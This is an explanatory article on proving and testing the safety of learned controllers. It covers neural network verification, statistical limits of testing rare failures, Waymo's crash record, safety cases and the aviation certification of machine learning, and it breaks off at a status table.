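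Rounding is another problem because it can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. A computer working with about 16 digits calculates (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ as 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 as 1. The same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs on two chips that add numbers in different orders. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports that every verifier its authors knew of could miss some outputs a network produces in practice. They expect a remedy to need strong assumptions about the hardware and software. The proof for the drone would have to cover the calculations its computer performs, and engineers might have to repeat the proof after changing the chip.

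### From one command to a whole flight

Each command changes the network's next input, so a limit on each command doesn't prove that the drone lands safely. To prove that a flight is safe, a verifier starts with a set of possible states and computes every command the network could give. It then uses the equations of motion to compute every state the drone could reach by the next cycle, and repeats both steps from those states. If none of the reachable states is unsafe, the flight is safe for the period the calculation covers.

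The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow with each cycle. Suppose the drone is up to 1 m to either side of the pad's centre, and the controller removes half of the offset in each cycle. The true range shrinks to ±0.5 m after one cycle. But interval arithmetic adds an offset of up to 1 m to a correction of up to 0.5 m in either direction, which gives ±1.5 m. After ten cycles, or one second, the drone is within 1 mm of the centre, while the bound has grown to ±58 m. Better methods track how the correction depends on the offset, but they still approximate a little in each cycle.

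*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four programs on 12 problems of this kind. None of the controllers had more than 1,000 neurons. In one problem, a simulated quadcopter has to climb to about 1 m and stay there. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does, while CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and split the starting states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove it only when the range of each uncertain starting value was 100 times smaller.

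No verification program solved a spacecraft-docking problem in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the target. The simulated flights looked stable, but the reachable set computed by one program, CORA, "explodes over time". Training a controller on sets of states instead of single states can make it faster to verify. For a controller that steers a robot around an obstacle, this training cut CORA's verification time from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds.

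Another problem concerns VerticalCAS, a related collision-avoidance system that gives a pilot advice on climbing and descending once a second. The aircraft is descending towards another one 129 to 133 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. Both CORA and CROWN-Reach obtained these results:

| Initial descent | Pilot responds moderately | Pilot responds as badly as the advice permits |
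|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | proved | proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | proved | violated |
| 25.5 feet per second | violated | violated |
| 28.5 feet per second | violated | violated |

The violations do not necessarily show a fault in the networks. A moderate response to "do not descend" is an upward acceleration of 9.4 feet per second squared. If the aircraft is descending at 25.5 feet per second, it then needs 25.5²/(2 × 9.4), or about 35 feet, to stop descending, but it has at most 33 feet, so even immediate advice not to descend would come too late. A useful proof must therefore start from states in which the aircraft can still recover.

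### Images that nobody can list

The controllers in these problems receive the machine's exact state as a few numbers, but the drone's controller relies on a camera network. Nobody can write down the input set *X* for that network, because *X* would have to contain every image of the pad, in any light and under any pattern of snow, and no image without a pad. A rule that sorted images this way would be a perfect pad detector, and the drone wouldn't need the network.

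Verifiers therefore prove properties of camera networks only for small or precisely modelled changes to given images. In one set of VNN-COMP problems, a camera in a room moves by, for example, up to 0.01 mm in either direction. In 93 of 100 cases, α,β-CROWN proved that the network would still recognise the object, and in six it found counterexamples. If each proof covered 0.02 mm, the drone's descent from 10 m would take 500,000 proofs, and these would cover only a single straight path over one pad in one kind of light.

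Researchers have responded by modelling the camera. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) expresses a mathematical camera model as a neural network with weights set by hand and joins it to the network that lands the aircraft. The combined network takes the aircraft's position as input, so engineers can specify *X* as a range of positions. The proof assumes that the real camera produces the images the model predicts, so it does not cover snow or glare if the model leaves them out.

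A generative model can learn to produce the images a controller receives. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applied this to an aircraft steering along a runway with a camera on its wing. The controller's input was an image of 128 numbers, but the aircraft's state was only two numbers, its sideways offset and heading. The generator turns the state into plausible images, so a verifier can work with ranges of states. This adds the assumption that the generator can produce every image that matters.

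*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tests how realistic such images are for taxiing and for emergency braking. The perception network estimates the aircraft's sideways position or, for braking, the distance to what lies ahead. The paper compares the network's estimates from generated images with its estimates from real images kept out of training, plotting the median and the middle half of each set. Agreement in that range is encouraging, but dangerous images are likely to be rare, and these plots can miss differences in rare cases. If neither the training images nor the test images include a snow-covered runway, the comparison can't show that the generator never produces one.

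Engineers can also leave images out of the proof by using a perception contract, a stated limit on the perception error. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) takes this approach to automatic landing. For the drone, the contract might limit the camera network's error to 0.6 m. If engineers can prove that the controller and the wind add at most 0.2 m, the drone lands within 0.8 m of the centre, inside the 1.0 m limit. The proof is valid for any camera network that meets the contract, but it assumes that this one does, and engineers need data to support that assumption. If they use a conformal bound that the error may exceed once in 1,000 landings, the proof can't guarantee a rate of missed landings below 1 in 1,000.

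*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learned a contract from data for a real quadcopter landing on a marked pad. The quadcopter combined the pad's position from its camera with its own position from a motion-capture system. The main source of error was that the two measurements were not synchronised. If the quadcopter moves at 2 metres per second and its camera lags by a tenth of a second, the pad appears 20 cm from its true position, even if the network makes no error on any image.

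## Testing for failures too rare to observe

A proof about the drone's landing may assume that its camera network is never more than 0.6 m off. To find out how often that is true, engineers have to fly landings and count the failures. Suppose they fly 500 landings without a failure. The drone may be nearly perfect, but one that fails on average once in 300 landings would also complete 500 without a failure 19% of the time.

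### The rule of three

If each landing fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* landings without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers usually look for the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. So *n* trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 landings, the drone needs 3,000 clean landings. The exact figure is 2,995, the same number that a dependable conformal bound required.

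The 95% means that a drone whose failure rate is above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the drone is good enough. A good drone can also fail the test. One that fails once in 10,000 landings, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000. After one failure, the engineers need about 4,740 landings in total, with no second failure.

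The rule also assumes that the test landings are independent and resemble those in service. Three thousand landings on one dry pad in May reveal little about landings in December. Trials are also not independent when a whole fleet meets the same problem at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire put out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated the dark junctions as four-way stops, but some asked remote staff for confirmation, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes cars blocked at several junctions. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that night without a crash, but because the crossings all took place during the same outage, they are statistically closer to one trial of a large power cut than to 7,000 independent trials.

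For the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A single aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years to log them, and 1,000 aircraft would need about 342 years.

### Why more testing does not rescue software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to observe such rare failures in flight software. If a program is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single computer would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With ten thousand computers running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

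They then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls during debugging. In an earlier experiment, programmers repaired a program each time it failed, and its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

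The other shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time, which works for a system that receives few inputs. If a program handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for the first failure falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control program handles at least ten inputs a second and tends to use most of its computer's capacity, so its tests can't run much faster than real time.

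Computers have become much faster and cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but point out that this leaves doubt about the test equipment and the check that decides whether each answer is right. If that check misses a whole class of errors, even a billion tests will not reveal them.

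In their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from what a person can reasonably believe after a clean test. For someone with no prior knowledge of a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a program runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about a one in 10,000 chance of running another 10 million. Much more confidence than that has to come from what the assessor believed before the test. In one example, a program is required to have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without a failure, but is tested for only 1,000. An assessor can accept it only by essentially believing that it meets the requirement before the test begins.

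Repairing a fault can introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out by testing except to run the repaired program for a long time.

### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years. If deaths did occur and the company wanted to estimate the death rate to within 20%, it would need about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

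Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, an autonomous vehicle would need to drive only about 4 million miles without a reported injury to show, with 95% confidence, that its injury rate is below the human rate.

Derek Jones, a software researcher, called the 400-year figure "just silly" on a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025. He asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can show before anyone allows its cars on the road in large numbers. A fleet of 100,000 is already mass operation, and the public would be taking part in the test. Jones's arithmetic is right, but a country that relied on his test would learn whether the cars were safe enough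 only after allowing them on the road in large numbers.

### Making failures more frequent in a simulator

Importance sampling makes rare conditions common in a simulation, then corrects for having done so. Suppose the drone crashes only in gusts so strong that they occur in one landing in 100,000. In 10,000 ordinary simulated landings, engineers would probably see no crash. They can instead make the simulator produce such gusts 1,000 times as often and count each crash as a thousandth of a crash. They would then see about 100 crashes, and the estimate would be

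100 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 0.00001

which is the correct rate. In general, each crash counts *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p* is the real probability of the conditions *x* and *q* is their probability in the simulation.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2016), from the University of Michigan, used this method to simulate drivers cutting in front of an automated car. In 1,000 simulated miles, the car met as many dangerous situations as it would in 2 to 20 million miles on the road. The estimate is only as accurate as *p*. If strong gusts are ten times as common in reality as in the weather model, the estimated crash rate is ten times too low. A hazard the simulator never produces, such as snow on the pad, contributes nothing to the estimate.

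Adaptive stress testing searches for crashes in simulation. A learning program controls whatever the simulator would normally leave to chance, such as gusts and sensor noise. It gains points for making the drone crash and loses points for each unlikely disturbance, so it learns to find the most likely ways to crash. Ritchie Lee and colleagues (2015) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. It found near-collisions better than random simulation did, and the ones it found were more probable. Engineers can study these cases and repair the system, but the method doesn't estimate how often the system fails, and it may miss crashes that are possible.

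In scenario-based testing, engineers list the kinds of situation a system will face, test each one separately and weight each result by how often that situation occurs. Suppose 1% of a drone's landing pads have snow on them. A thousand random landings would include only about ten on snow. If engineers instead simulate 1,000 snowy landings without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate on snow below 0.3%, so snow adds less than 0.003% to the overall rate. It would take about 100,000 random landings to get as much evidence about snow. But if the drone moves to a city where 20% of the pads are snowy, snow could add as much as 0.06%.

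Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. If the simulation is accurate, this is good evidence that the software avoids the fatal mistakes people make. However, crashes caused by people can't reveal mistakes that only the software makes, and driving into closed freeway lanes may be one of them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites a call for better statistical grounds for judging when to stop such testing and how much risk remains.

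### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide more data. Suppose that in 1,000 landings the drone touches down more than 0.4 m from the centre 100 times, more than 0.6 m away ten times and more than 0.8 m away once. The number of landings beyond a given distance falls tenfold with each additional 0.2 m. If this pattern continues to the edge of the safe area at 1.0 m, the drone will land outside it once in 10,000 landings.

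Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) used a method of this kind at road junctions. They measured the time between one car leaving the point where two paths cross and another car reaching it. A gap of zero would be a collision, so they extrapolated from the shortest gaps to estimate how often collisions would happen. The estimates were related to the number of recorded crashes, but short observation periods made them imprecise.

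The extrapolation assumes that accidents are extreme versions of near misses. This may be true of gusts, since a slightly stronger gust pushes the drone slightly further. But a network that mistakes the edge of the snow for the edge of the pad may be 10 cm off on one landing and 1.5 m off on the next, without ever making errors of intermediate size.

Developers of self-driving cars have also counted disengagements, in which a human driver takes over. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims. The number could fall because the car has improved or because its drivers have come to trust it too much.

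Predictions about rare events can be badly wrong even with plenty of relevant data. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) tested common models of how drivers move, using recordings from German motorways. The task was easier than it would be on the road, because the models were given each car's target lane and tested only on situations similar to those in the training data. The bell curve, which most such models use, was accurate for movements with a probability of 1 in 100 or more but very inaccurate for rarer ones. Combining up to four bell curves did not help. The models' probabilities for rare movements were often wrong by several orders of magnitude.

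Most methods for planning around people had safety targets of at most 99.9% of ten-second plans, which allows a violation about every three hours. Cheng and colleagues wanted a limit of one in 100 million, but the data could not support it. Very wide margins don't solve the problem either, because when the researchers widened a car's predicted path to five standard deviations, it spread into the neighbouring lanes, where other cars need to drive.

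This finding also affects importance sampling. If a driver model underestimates the frequency of sudden swerves by a factor of 1,000, the weights will have the same error, and the simulation will underestimate the crashes that swerves cause, however long it runs.

### Counting what was known before the test

The rule of three uses only the test results. But engineers who have given the drone a verified backup have some reason to trust it before its first landing, and Bayesian inference combines that trust with the results. Choosing a convenient mathematical form for the prior belief can add assumptions nobody meant to make, so Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor commits to one or two statements about the prior belief, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them.

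Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the drone fails at most once in 100,000 landings. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% probability is on a failure rate just above the limit of one in 1,000. The odds that the drone meets the limit start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each landing without a failure improves the odds by about 0.1%, so the engineers need about 750 such landings instead of 3,000. If they start with only 10% confidence, they need about 5,200.

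Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

| Assumption before the test | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| None (Kalra and Paddock) | 275 million |
| 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | 69 million |
| 10% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | 476 million |

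The saving holds only if the 90% confidence is justified. A company might base that confidence on its record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90%, the company would need eight earlier systems that all met the same goal. It would also have to know that they met it, which takes decades of operation if the goal is very demanding.

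Caution in one part of the calculation doesn't guarantee a cautious result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that after a very long test without failures, the usual assumption of independent trials can produce the most optimistic conclusion that the assessor's beliefs allow. The test records also need enough detail. Suppose a car's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad found that if the log records only the total of four failures, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to interpret the log conservatively.

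### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has the largest field record of any driverless system. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares how many crashes they had with how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

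| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. With three serious crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number extends only to about nine, far below 58.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo weights the human crash rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. It also raises the human injury-crash rate because the police never hear about 32% of these crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows don't use this adjustment, so it does not account for the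 result.

One could object that a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a fairer standard. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, partly answers the point about new cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

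The best independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for people.

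IIHS was more critical of the federal reporting system than of Waymo. About a quarter of the reported crashes had to be excluded, for instance because the automation was off or no crash had actually occurred. Companies don't have to report their mileage, and only Waymo publishes it, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS considers the system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

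Waymo's figures cover only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. The figures also have no separate category for deaths, and Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to assess the death rate. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. Even a record with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing, at 95% confidence, that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely but does not measure it.

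### A new city or a new version

Most of Waymo's analysis pools the miles driven by every software version. Pooling increases statistical power but cannot show whether the latest version is as safe as the average of its predecessors. As Strigini notes, the assumption that the system and its surroundings stay the same is normally false. Waymo assesses each new version separately before release.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the earlier evidence still counts after a change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which under the 90% assumption in the table is enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers. The company then updates the software or moves the car to another city. If the company is certain that the car will be at least as safe as before, it needs no more miles. If it is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more, and if it is 80% confident,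 about 170 million more.

The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because only miles driven with the new version can remove the 20% chance that it is worse. A fleet that covers 4 million miles a week would take about ten months to drive that far, and by then the company would probably have changed the software again.

Companies can limit the danger by expanding in steps. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose limiting initial operation enough to keep the risk acceptable, then using each safe period to justify more operation. This exposes fewer people while the evidence is weak, but it doesn't reduce the number of miles needed to demonstrate safety.

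### How often researchers try a robot policy

Tests of learned robot policies are tiny by comparison. One policy in *SO-101 Bench* had nine real attempts at a task, one test of SentryVLA had 20 trials, and Lee and Har's test on a real arm had 50. A policy that succeeds in all nine attempts could still have a failure rate as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. After 20 attempts without a failure, the upper limit is 14%. (The 3/*n* shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials, and gives 33% for nine.)

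These numbers are often sufficient to show that one policy is much better than another, which is the aim of most of the studies. Showing that a robot arm fails less than once in 1,000 attempts would take 3,000 attempts without a failure, or 100 hours at two minutes each. A laboratory could run that many, since the team that taught a robot to fold laundry ran 600 in each round of practice. The result would apply only to similar objects, lighting and starting positions. After retraining the policy, the researchers would have to repeat the 3,000 attempts or justify their confidence that the new version is no worse.

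## Making the safety case and obtaining approval

Suppose the drone completes 2,995 test landings without a failure. Before letting it fly over a city, an authority also needs to know whether the test pads resembled customers' pads, whether the software has changed since the tests, and how safely the drone climbs away. Engineers answer such questions in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method spread in Britain after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The inquiry recommended that offshore operators justify the safety of their own platforms to the regulator instead of only following detailed rules.

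### From a claim to its evidence

A safety case starts with a claim. For the drone, the claim might be that at most one landing in 1,000 ends outside the safe area, in daylight, in light wind and on a marked pad free of snow. Engineers break this into smaller claims until a test report or a proof can support each one directly. They also list the assumptions that the argument relies on but does not establish. They often draw the result as a tree in goal structuring notation.

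In the drone's tree, "the camera network is accurate" and "the drone detects when the network is wrong" need separate branches.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The network is more than 1.0 m off in at most 2% of landings | landings on surveyed pads | customers' pads look like the test pads |
| The drone still lands in at most 5% of those cases | landings in which engineers made the network fail | staged errors are as easy to detect as real ones |
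| At most one climb in 2,000 ends in a crash | climbs in gusts and with a low battery | nobody strings new cables over the pad |
| The drone flies only in its operational design domain | checks of light, wind and snow before each flight | customers report snow on their pads |

The first two limits multiply to 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, the permitted rate. About 150 landings without a large error would support the first claim at 95% confidence. The second concerns only landings in which the network is wrong, and engineers would need 59 of these, with the drone detecting the error every time. If the network is wrong in 2% of landings, they would have to fly about 2,950 to collect 59, which is nearly as many as they would need to test the whole drone directly. Splitting the claim therefore reduces the number of landings needed only if engineers can cause errors deliberately, for example by covering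 part of a pad with snow.

A single claim about accuracy could also hide a dangerous change. Suppose the company retrains the network and halves its large errors to 1% of landings, but the new errors look more plausible and the drone fails to detect 15% of them. It now lands outside the safe area in 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015 of landings, so it no longer meets its limit even though the network is more accurate.

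### Templates for the argument

Engineers need not invent such an argument from nothing. AMLAS, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for arguing that a learned component is safe. It has six stages, each of which ends with a piece of argument for the engineers to complete. For the drone's network, they might go as follows:

1. Work out from the hazard analysis what the drone needs from the network.
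2. Turn this into requirements that developers can test, such as a largest error at each height and in each kind of light.
3. Specify the images to collect, and justify that they are relevant, complete, accurately labelled and balanced.
4. Train the network and record why the developers chose its design.
5. Test it on images that the developers have not seen.
6. Install it in the drone and check that the rest of the system tolerates its remaining errors.

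AMLAS covers supervised learning, in which developers train a network on labelled examples. A controller that learns by trial and error produces its training data as it learns, so stage 3 has no fixed set of images to examine. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to this kind of learning, with a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding as its example.

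The standard UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the whole product and applies to machines that operate without human supervision. It lists hazards, common mistakes and other topics that a safety case must address, and a company that leaves one out has to justify the omission. The standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. It also calls for an independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation to check whether a claim still holds. If the drone's safety case claims that large errors occur in 2% of landings and the rate reaches 4% in a new city, the company has to revise the case even if no drone has crashed.

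### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), found fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, and that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems, the main contractor, had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, without making this clear to its customer.

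Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argued in 2011 that even careful engineers, when asked to show that a system is safe, tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She would ask them to show that it is unsafe. An engineer trying to refute the claim that the drone's network is accurate would look for landing pads covered in snow, whereas one trying to support it might photograph a hundred clean ones.

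Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them with the people who operate the aircraft, and calling them risk cases. Researchers have tried to build doubts into the safety argument itself. In eliminative argumentation, developed by John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, engineers list the reasons why a claim might be false and gain confidence only as they rule these out. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call such reasons defeaters, and want the case to record any that remain. One defeater for the drone's second claim is that the same snowstorm that disrupts the camera might ice up the beacon.

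This makes it harder to ignore a doubt, but somebody still has to think of it. An outside assessor may help, although Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the assessor on the Nimrod project, had endorsed the work without checking it properly. Indicators collected in service are a better safeguard against confirmation bias because the people writing the case do not choose which pads the drone will meet. However, these indicators are available only after approval. There is also little controlled evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents.

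### Why aviation's software rules do not fit

Makers of aircraft software normally follow the DO-178C standard. Its five assurance levels match the five severity classes, running from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. At the upper levels, engineers write detailed requirements, trace the code back to them and show that their tests have exercised the code.

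In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why a neural network breaks this chain. Engineers don't write a requirement for every way a landing pad can look. Those requirements are implicit in the training images, so if no image shows a half-covered pad, no document will show that the case is missing. Engineers also can't trace an individual weight in the network to a requirement.

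Code coverage, the usual measure of whether engineers have tested enough, also loses its value for neural networks. Suppose a written program limits the descent to 0.5 metres per second below 3 m and to 2 metres per second above that. A test at 5 m does not run the line for low heights, and a coverage tool will report that line as untested. A network that does the same job uses all its neurons to some degree at every height, so one test at 5 m can achieve 100% coverage without examining the network's behaviour near the ground.

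The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that traditional design assurance is not enough for such systems, but what should replace it is still an open question.

### Learning assurance

Under EASA's learning assurance process, applicants must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the network meets its requirements and copes with new and slightly altered inputs. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from the aircraft's requirements to the code and back up through tests of increasingly large parts. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and training, making a W. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean developed the process together.

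For the drone, the engineers would first write requirements for the network and its images. They would then collect the images, train the network and test it on images they had not used for training. Next they would convert it to run on the drone's small computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its answers. Finally, they would test it as part of the drone. If they later changed the computer, they would have to work out which of these steps to repeat.

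EASA also wants a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than in its tests. In the simplest case, the engineers test a finished network on *n* images from separate landings, drawn at random from the conditions of service. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is then above the measured one by at most

√(ln 20 / 2*n*)

For 10,000 images, that is 1.2 percentage points. A measured rate of 1% would support a claim of 2.2%, which is slightly too high for the 2% in the drone's safety case. With 20,000 images, the same measured rate would be enough. EASA commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project, to find practical ways of meeting EASA's learning assurance objectives, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list these bounds among the project's subjects.

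EASA expects more than accuracy in tests. Under the second issue of its concept paper, published in 2024, applicants define an operational design domain for the network. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay inside that domain and indicate how confident it is in its output. This is the distinction between the first two branches of the drone's safety case.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and how the operator will notice that performance is declining or that the data have changed. It adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person's role must be realistic in abnormal conditions too. The crew of Air France 447 had such a role but had not been trained for the situation in which they had to perform it.

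### Guidance first or cases first

EASA is writing general guidance before it makes detailed rules for each part of aviation. The guidance sorts applications by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems cooperate with one, and Level 3 systems may act with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on how bad a failure would be. Issue 2 of the guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 in June 2026, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, in which programs reason with explicit rules.

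These concept papers are not binding. In November 2025, EASA took the first step towards law by publishing NPA 2025-07, which proposes general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. A second proposal will adapt these standards to individual areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Companies do not have to wait for the new rules, because EASA already applies its guidance to individual projects through special conditions.

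The FAA starts from individual projects and expects general standards to follow. Its roadmap, summarised in an FAA (2024) presentation, uses existing regulation as far as possible. It also separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in service. The first approvals are for learned AI only.

The best-known case is a neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose this function because little could go wrong. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D, the lowest level with any safety effect, and the network only replaces a slower conventional calculation. In *Certifying the Future*, Evans (2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins said the aim was to test the certification path, which took more than a year of work with the FAA. Collins described the network's operating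 conditions, training data and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, a document that settles how Collins may show that the network complies with the rules but does not by itself approve a product for sale.

Ford stressed that the network is frozen after training and always gives the same output for the same input. This makes the network easier to test and an accident easier to reconstruct, but it doesn't make errors less likely, because a frozen network also repeats its mistakes.

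The two authorities also disagree about what counts as good evidence. Industry and regulators are drafting a common standard, ED-324 in Europe (EUROCAE) and ARP6983 in the United States (SAE), which follows the W-shaped process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft puts too much weight on how developers built a network and too little on the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties and show that the deployed system meets them. The properties include the expected error, the confidence in the output, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. EASA's main worry is that the standard will come too late for its rules.

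The FAA has a point, because a team can document every step and still produce a network that fails at dusk. But tests of the finished network cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates, which is why aviation came to rely on scrutiny of the development process. A drone maker would want approval from both the FAA and EASA, and Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and for Collins, fear having to prepare the evidence twice. In June 2026, the two agencies announced regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*.

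The FAA is also studying arguments that resemble safety cases. In a technical report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply an approach called overarching properties to a system that helps line an aircraft up with the runway. The applicant must argue for three things: that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system behaves as intended, and that any parts not needed for the intended behaviour do no unacceptable harm. The third is hard to argue for a neural network because nobody can identify those parts.

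### What authorities accept in late 2026

ED-324 had not been published at the start of December 2026. The committee had aimed for June, but EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

| Item | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | published March 2024 | Levels 1 and 2 |
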